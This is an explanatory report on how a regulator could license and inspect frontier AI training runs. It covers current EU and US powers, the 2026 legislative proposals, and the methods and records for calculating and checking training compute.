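# What regulators can inspect inside a frontier AI training run they license

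## What a training licence would cover and what powers exist today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. A developer makes one in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Only a handful of companies can pay for such runs, and governments have so far let them decide when to start one. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the chief executive of one of these companies proposed schemes that would let a public authority suspend or forbid a model's training as well as its sale.

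An authority with that power needs to know how much computing went into the run, what data it used, what the partly trained model could do, and how the finished model performed in tests. Nearly all of this information sits on the developer's own machines. How much of it an outsider can check without taking the developer's word depends first on what happens in a run and what traces it leaves.

### The stages of a run

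Before training starts, engineers prepare the data. They gather text, code, images and recordings from the web and from purchased archives, and have older models write more material to specification. They remove duplicates, spam and anything else they do not want the model to learn, then decide how much of each kind of material to train on. This stage produces crawl logs, contracts with publishers, filtering programs, lists of sources and the data set itself.

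The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of this text and other data. The model receives a batch of passages and predicts each next word or fragment of a word. A program computes how wrong the predictions were and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, in the direction that would have made the predictions better. This repeats with new batches for weeks or months. Engineers watch the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that they kept out of the training data, so lower is better. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment, so that training can resume from there if chips fail.

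Pretraining leaves an extensive record, including the code, the settings, the loss curve, a series of checkpoints, and logs of machines that went offline. The code, data, settings and checkpoints, arranged in order, make up a training transcript that someone else could use to repeat parts of the run. Other companies also hold evidence of the run, such as the electricity supplier and, where the developer rents its chips, the cloud company.

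In post-training, developers shape the pretrained model's skills and behaviour. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The records are the tasks, the graders, the scored attempts and more checkpoints. They are messier than pretraining records because developers branch one pretrained model into many variants, drop most of them, and return to an older checkpoint when a branch turns out badly. A training run clearly begins at the first pretraining step, but its end, the last post-training step, is harder to identify because a developer can always train a finished model further.

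Employees then use the model inside the company, often before any customer does, to work on the company's software and on research towards the next model. This leaves access logs, prompts, outputs and records of the model's permissions. Finally, the company releases the model as a service or publishes its weights, usually with a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and test results. Anyone can then question the model and compare its answers with the card. Before release, outsiders cannot get evidence without someone's permission, which partly explains why most AI law starts there.

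### What a licence to train is

A training licence is permission that a developer must hold before starting a training run above a stated size, or before continuing a run past a stated point. The licensing authority may refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, or suspend or revoke it. The developer must make the case for the licence and wait for the authority's decision.

Several weaker arrangements have similar names. Approval to release applies to a finished model. By then the weights can be stolen, and employees may have worked with the model for months. Under a duty to notify, the developer must tell an authority about a run but may go ahead even if the authority objects. In a voluntary test, the developer agrees to give a model to a government laboratory and can stop doing so. The two best-known such laboratories are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK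 AI Security Institute (AISI).

A power to stop a training run by emergency order resembles a licence more closely than these other powers do, but the default is different. Under an emergency power, training proceeds unless an official intervenes, so the official must already know enough to intervene and must then defend the decision.

When a developer applies for a licence to train a model, the authority has no model to test yet, unlike when it licenses a release. It can review the training plan, the data centre's security, the behaviour of the developer's previous model and a forecast of the new one. It has to collect all other evidence during the run, as a condition of the licence. The licence's effectiveness therefore depends largely on how well the authority can check that the developer is keeping to the conditions.

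### Correctness and completeness

For every property of a training run, an inspector has to establish correctness (whether what the developer declared is true) and completeness (whether the developer declared everything the licence covers). To test correctness, the inspector compares a declaration with an object such as a log or a checkpoint. The inspector has no such object when testing completeness, because the aim is to rule out something that nobody has mentioned.

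A developer's declaration can be accurate but incomplete. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would count a general-purpose model as a frontier model once its training has taken more than 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps on a chip, or FLOPs), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer declares a pretraining run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors confirm the figure from chip logs and power bills. Meanwhile, the developer uses another 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations for reinforcement learning in a second data centre and does not declare them. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the model is over the threshold, but the authority believes it is under, and auditing the declared run would not reveal the error.

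### The law in December 2026

No government appears to license training runs. The United States, the European Union and China all let a company begin one without asking permission. China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Providers of many public generative AI services there must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms, but the 2023 rules exempt developers who offer nothing to the public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The company did not need outside approval for either date.

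The EU has the strongest powers in force. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the Act's compute threshold, or when the developer learns that it will. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to keep technical documentation, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its main enforcement powers are in Articles 91 to 93.

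Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation, which must cover the model's design, training method, data origins and computing used. The Commission may also demand any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. It may appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious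 risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has considerable power to investigate a training run after it happens, but no power over the run itself. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the heaviest measure in Article 93 is removing a model from sale. Four months is also a short time to build an enforcement practice, so for now the articles are a better guide to the Commission's legal powers than to how it uses them.

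American state law requires less. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has much the same requirements. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the two laws' transparency provisions substantially identical, but notes that a company can satisfy California's with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, as xAI did. New York's financial regulator will have some power to make rules under the RAISE Act. Neither state can inspect or halt a training run in progress.

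President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2026 executive order calls for voluntary tests before release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public. He calls this a de facto licensing regime and objects that officials improvised it from powers not designed for AI, without due process for the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. The United States therefore already has a form of release approval, though no statute was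 written for it. An export order of this kind restricts who may use a model but doesn't give officials any information about how the developer trained it.

### What the proposals would let an authority see and stop

A bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress had already proposed a dedicated regulator, an AI Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. In 2026, proposals for regulation began to cover training itself, and those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, show how quickly this changed.

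In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on aviation. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment. The proposal covers only approval to release a model. Amodei thought it too early to go further, though he allowed that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. The draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in October was narrower. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could prohibit the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage.

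Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) published an outline for legislation with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This time the government's power to block extended to "internal frontier training/deployments". He still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. His principles differ considerably in what they would let an authority see inside a training run.

The principle on risk assessment would require a company to assess risks, including those of alignment, monitoring and security, each time it starts training a new frontier model or puts one to internal use. The authority would get this assessment at the right time, but the developer would write it. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, with sensitive details going to independent evaluators or regulators. The principle on testing and auditing would have government agencies, or organisations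 they license, test the models. It also includes the power to block, which Amodei wants subject to a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with roughly the access of an employee, would verify that the company's safety practices work as it describes.

The remaining principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a markedly stronger model may not help develop later ones. To enforce that, an inspector would have to examine the internal-use stage and establish which model staff were using, for what work, and from what date. The last principle, moderating the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry, is the least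 developed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had complained earlier in the month that no one knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it, and a statement of principles does not resolve that complaint.

The Great American AI Act takes a more conventional approach and would rely on auditors. CAISI would become a regulator in its own right, with $100 million a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license "independent verification organizations", which large frontier developers would have to hire. These organizations would audit a developer twice a year, and again whenever the director asked, and would report to the director. They would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft treats the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Both the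 benefits and the risk would be guesses, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

The authority would thus see a run only through someone else's report. Bullock finds the draft unclear about what the authority could stop. CAISI could penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor or open its records, but a developer that did both might be free to ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by employees would not count as deployed.

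A separate bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in July, the FRONTIER Act, would close much of this gap. It grew out of the same framework. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The damage threshold, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, is similar to the one in Anthropic's draft. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Federal bodies could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic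 risk only through this procedure, which would presumably rule out another improvisation like the one in June if officials relied on those grounds.

The bill would let the Secretary stop training, but it would not create a licence, because training could go ahead until the Secretary acted. To act, the Secretary would need evidence that a model, possibly a half-trained one, poses a present or impending risk. The bill again relies on auditors to find that evidence. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to give their auditors access to unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Whether an auditor could find such a risk would depend on the quality of the records and the auditor's means of checking them.

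Other proposals cover only a model's release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not published any bill text. OpenAI's own framework would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model.

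None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. At the end of November, Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that they will try to regulate AI, but that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

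### The critics and their answers

Many of the objections concern who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that this hardly matters. Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The rules its chief executive favours would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows, and Karpf expects him to revise any that hinder the company. An industry that writes its own regulation ends up with a regulator that serves it, which economists call regulatory capture.

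Karpf's criticism is strongest on embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they have the force of government and the threat of very large fines behind them. He also argues that matching the pay of Anthropic's engineers would mean taking money from people with a stake in the company, while evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in fraud.

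In September, Amodei asked companies to make voluntary commitments, but his November outline calls for a law that binds all of them. He writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single defector could put the public at risk. He also rejects two favours that a company trying to capture its regulator would be expected to seek. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should mainly be a floor that states may exceed, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability for harm. Both congressional drafts are more generous to the industry on the first point, because they would override state laws on frontier AI. Bullock thinks the Great American AI Act's sweeping override makes the bill, as it stands, worse than no bill.

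Who pays the auditors is still a problem. Bullock sees the same fault in Illinois's new law, which has developers hire their own auditors. By default, he argues, the auditors will compete to be the least trouble to their customers. He proposes a federal licence for auditors, with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of revocation. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly report by Congress's audit office on how independent the auditors are. These precautions are reasonable, but the developer would still choose its auditor.

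A government that did the inspecting itself would avoid that problem but run short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so the check works only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every release. The paper adds, however, that with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster than building a private market of assessors from scratch. Bullock argues that the shortage is a reason to act soon, because technical expertise takes more than a few months to build and a government that waits until it urgently needs inspectors will not have them. He admits that much depends on the enthusiasm of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has shown little.

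Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the first three principles and the power to block training. He doubts that any administrative process can remove contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have a government make them than the companies. His more serious doubt is about what to control, as he would rather cap the computing that companies devote to AI research than block individual models when they reach some level of capability.

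Lifland's group estimates from its modelling that Anthropic's delay, which held up a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued, postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It also estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before each new model could assist in research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland stresses that these figures are uncertain and suspects that the first is slightly too low. But if they are even roughly right, an authority that controlled only the start date of pretraining would have little influence over when dangerous capabilities arrive. A useful licence would also need to cover post-training and internal use, where records are messiest and hardest to verify as complete.

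## Measuring how much compute a run used

Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington use training compute to decide which models to regulate, and a licensing law would probably use it to decide which runs need a licence. Engineers have to calculate it, because no instrument in a data centre measures it directly. They can use either the size of the model and its training data or the number of chips and how long they ran. The two calculations draw on different records, so an inspector with both sets of records can check one result against the other.

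### Two ways to calculate the figure

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When it processes a token, each of its weights (engineers call them parameters when they count them) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about two operations per parameter. Training must then work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the resulting formula for a whole run:

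training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the work of relating words to each other across a long passage. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 per cent more. But only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts. A developer who trained mostly on book-length passages would need the fuller calculation.

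The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their parts, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has roughly 1 trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. An inspector who entered K2's total parameter count would overstate the run's compute about thirtyfold.

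The second calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieved, and it is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A run might use 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation for 70 days (6.05 million seconds), they would perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

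The total falls to 1.8 × 10²⁵ if utilisation was 30 per cent and rises to 3.0 × 10²⁵ if it was 50 per cent. All three totals are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so getting utilisation wrong would not matter much here. But if the same chips ran for only 30 days, the total would be 0.8, 1.0 or 1.3 × 10²⁵, and whether the developer had to notify anyone would depend on utilisation.

Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent. Utilisation also varies between stages of a run. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report that applies the EU's hardware formula, uses 85 per cent for continued pretraining and 35 and 56 per cent for two stages of reinforcement learning. The developer estimated these figures from small models, and the 85 per cent figure is suspiciously high. The drop in reinforcement learning is easier to believe, because chips sit idle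 while graders finish scoring. An inspector who applied the pretraining figure to the first reinforcement learning stage would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.4.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. It typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the inspector must know which format each stage used. The data sheet lists both speeds, but the inspector can learn which one applies only from the developer's settings and code.

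### The records and who holds them

Several kinds of record support these inputs. Some are in the hands of other companies, which makes them harder for a developer to alter.

| Input | Supporting records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Model configuration, checkpoint files | Developer |
| Training tokens | Data set statistics, logs of the data fed to the model | Developer |
| Number of chips | Chip inventory, purchase records, cloud bills | Developer, chip seller, cloud company |
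| Time | Job scheduler logs, cloud bills, power readings | Developer, cloud company, electricity supplier |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's data sheet, number format in the training settings | Public (data sheet), developer (settings) |
| Utilisation | Logs of tokens processed per second | Developer |

A job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to tasks, and its logs record when each task started and ended. With these logs and the cloud bills, an inspector can confirm fairly well how many chips a run used and for how long. Utilisation is harder to confirm because almost all the evidence for it comes from the developer.

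Erben and colleagues nevertheless prefer the hardware method for regulation, because developers guard their chip usage less closely than a model's design and the size of its data set, and a cloud company could confirm chip usage without seeing the model. They add that the EU's AI Act does not clearly entitle the authorities to a cloud company's data. If a developer owns its data centres, regulators have no cloud company to ask and would have to turn to the chip seller or the electricity supplier.

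The volume of logs is another difficulty. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and a separate log for each chip would give inspectors too much to review. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for chips in use, utilisation and total running time. But averages are easier to manipulate, so an authority that accepts them should at least be able to demand the raw logs for days it chooses.

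Power readings give a rough check from outside. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling might double that. The 10,000 chips in the example would then draw about 14 megawatts and use about 23,500 megawatt-hours over 70 days. Energy use on that scale supports the claim that the chips were running, but doesn't reveal what they were computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did and comparing the estimate with the declared work. An inspector would need to know what utilisation and power draw to expect from a given task, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem.

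Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations. Even when researchers have to guess some inputs, the two usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. That is close enough to expose a gross misstatement, but a moderate one could go undetected. Suppose a developer declares the model in the example, but the bills show that the 10,000 chips ran for 100 days instead of 70. The declared total then implies a utilisation of 28 per cent, which is within the normal range. Yet the extra 30 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, would be enough for another 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. An authority needs other methods to find compute that a developer has left out of its declaration.

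### What counts towards the total

Both formulas can be correct and still give different totals if people disagree about which computation to count. The most detailed official answer is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially any that directly updates its weights. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

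Reinforcement learning falls under the general rule because it updates the weights and the model learns from the attempts it generates. The first formula needs adjusting for it, since generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on that token takes another six. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on them all. Generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations and training takes 6 × 10²⁴, for a total of a third of what pretraining took. If the developer trains on only a fifth of the attempts, the total falls to 3.2 × 10²⁴. Most of that is generation, which an inspector would miss by looking only at the tokens used for training. Compute used to train a separate model to grade the attempts doesn't count.

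The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute used for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave synthetic data out, because a developer can reuse it in other runs just like human writing, and an auditor who examines a data set can hardly tell which model wrote which parts. The Commission had little choice but to include it, since the Act's recitals mention synthetic data. To check this part of the total, an auditor would still need the logs of the model that wrote the data.

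Developers may leave failed experiments and exploratory research out of the compute total, on the grounds that only the lessons carry over to the final model. They may also leave out safety tests. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to measure one model, but they mean the scheduler logs will contain a lot of work that the developer doesn't have to declare. A developer who wanted a lower total could describe a useful branch of training as a failed experiment. To disprove that, an inspector would have to trace which checkpoint each later stage started from.

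When a developer fine-tunes its own older model, the compute adds to that model's total. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as work on the same model, including updates after release. A model that took 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain would therefore cross the threshold if its developer later used another 0.3 × 10²⁵ on updates. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if another company does the fine-tuning, it takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few companies will use that much, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute.

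The compute reported for a combined model can depend heavily on the counting rule. If a developer merges ten models into one mixture of experts, and each took 10²⁵ operations to train, the Commission's rule requires the developer to add them up and report 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, or 10²⁵, though they concede that a developer might exploit their rule to hide compute.

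Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, leaves a bigger gap because the Commission doesn't require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a frontier model while staying under a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or expanding a small one. A training licence would narrow the gap, because the larger model's run would need a licence too, but it wouldn't help if that run took place in another country.

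### The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Developers allocate chips long before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission. Otherwise, the developer must keep monitoring the total. A notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it.

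The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported estimate, slightly more than the 25 per cent by which the change in utilisation shifted the result in the worked example. This margin is realistic, but it means a developer could honestly report 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

American rules, from President Biden's revoked order to California's SB 53 and the draft Great American AI Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model in the worked example would be well over the European threshold but would need more than four times the compute to reach the American one.

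Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. Erben and colleagues think the EU chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. In 2025 they recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because they wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and feared that the AI Office could not examine many more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or raise their thresholds over time.

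Proposals for international agreements differ more widely on where to set compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give a figure. Those four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three of the four would also require licensing or monitoring above a lower limit, set at 10²² in one and 10²⁵ in the other two.

### What the number still reveals

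Regulators measure compute mainly because it indicates what a model will be able to do. New figures from Anthropic suggest that it has become a poorer guide. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that developers rarely share data on their training, though his article does. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates have typically been too high.

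backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov explains how his own estimate went wrong. He had inferred from prices and hardware that pretraining the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The first formula gives that total for 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov now guesses 450 billion and 60, which makes about 0.7 × 10²⁶. His method assumes that a larger model also gets more data, so an error in the size enters the formula twice. An authority that could read the model's configuration and token count would have had no need to guess.

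Nesov thinks that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. But a law that used only that threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models, as Anthropic itself has concluded. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers because it is worried about the models that a higher threshold misses. It now wants American law to adopt the figure that the EU's outside experts, worried about the AI Office's workload, had wanted to abandon a year earlier.

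Better algorithms are the main reason the figures have diverged. As researchers improve training methods and data, a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on a common scale and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in about 15 months, compared with 25 months at threefold and seven at sixtyfold. If Congress fixed the threshold at 10²⁶ and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European figure.

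These projections may exaggerate how quickly frontier abilities reach small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixtures of experts improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 for a run of 10²⁰ operations, but by a factor of four for a run of 10²⁵. A gain that a leading company measures at its own scale may therefore do little for someone with a few hundred chips.

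In 2025, Erben and colleagues believed that training compute, growing four- to fivefold a year, was still outpacing gains in efficiency, but they noted that thresholds could fail if efficiency began to improve faster than compute grew. McCandlish attributes many recent advances to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on them. If so, regulators will have to lower their thresholds. Lower thresholds would also cover older and weaker models that used a lot of compute, unless the law exempted models trained before a certain date.

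Total compute can also mislead because low-compute stages at the end of a run may matter more than their share suggests. Erben and colleagues calculate that one post-training stage of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. In the comparison they cite, this kind of training raised the average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such techniques can greatly strengthen particular abilities, including dangerous ones. A model can also do better when it uses more compute to work out each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

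*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who concludes that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is hard to answer if compute is the only test of risk, but a licensing authority could use compute for a more limited purpose.

### Compute as a first filter

A developer that applies for a licence has already reserved the chips and planned the run, so the authority can have a compute estimate when it decides whether to look more closely. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only to make that decision. Crossing one should trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, whose results should then help determine what the developer has to do. *Beyond Training*, which argues that thresholds don't govern anything that happens after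 training, still considers them useful for identifying models that may be highly capable.

Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold excludes people who could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $16 million to $32 million. Hobbyists and nearly all university groups would spend less than that, but a well-funded start-up might not.

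David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, since most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that figure. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently.

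The concern about smaller developers still has some force, depending on what they must do when they cross the threshold. Notifying an authority takes a company little work if it already tracks its compute, but waiting for a licence could hold up a start-up for months. An authority could require notification at 10²⁵ and use what it learns to decide which runs need a licence. It would also need a way to cover capable models below the threshold, which the European Commission can already designate on other criteria. In a licensing scheme, however, the evidence that a model should be covered, such as its pretraining loss, might appear only once training was well under way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the testing organisation METR who considers loss a much better measure for pacing than compute alone.

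How long compute remains useful even as a first filter depends on how much of it dangerous abilities require. backslashN fears that developers could soon reach those abilities on clusters that nobody monitors. Nesov is less pessimistic. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the improvements of 2026 made training three times as efficient, a model of the same strength would still need 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* warns that if the trend eventually allowed a single consumer chip to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls based on compute would probably become unworkable.

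An authority could also count all the compute a company uses to develop AI, across all its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor those figures. A company-wide total would not require rules for counting failed runs, merged models or distillation, because every chip-hour of research would count once. The inspector would still have to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, since the same chips can do both.

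## Re-running samples of the training record

A compute total, even an exact one, does not show which model the chips produced. A developer could declare a real run, with genuine logs and power bills, and then present a different model as its result. An inspector therefore needs to link the declared run to the declared weights. This is possible because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the next batches of data, the code and the settings can repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

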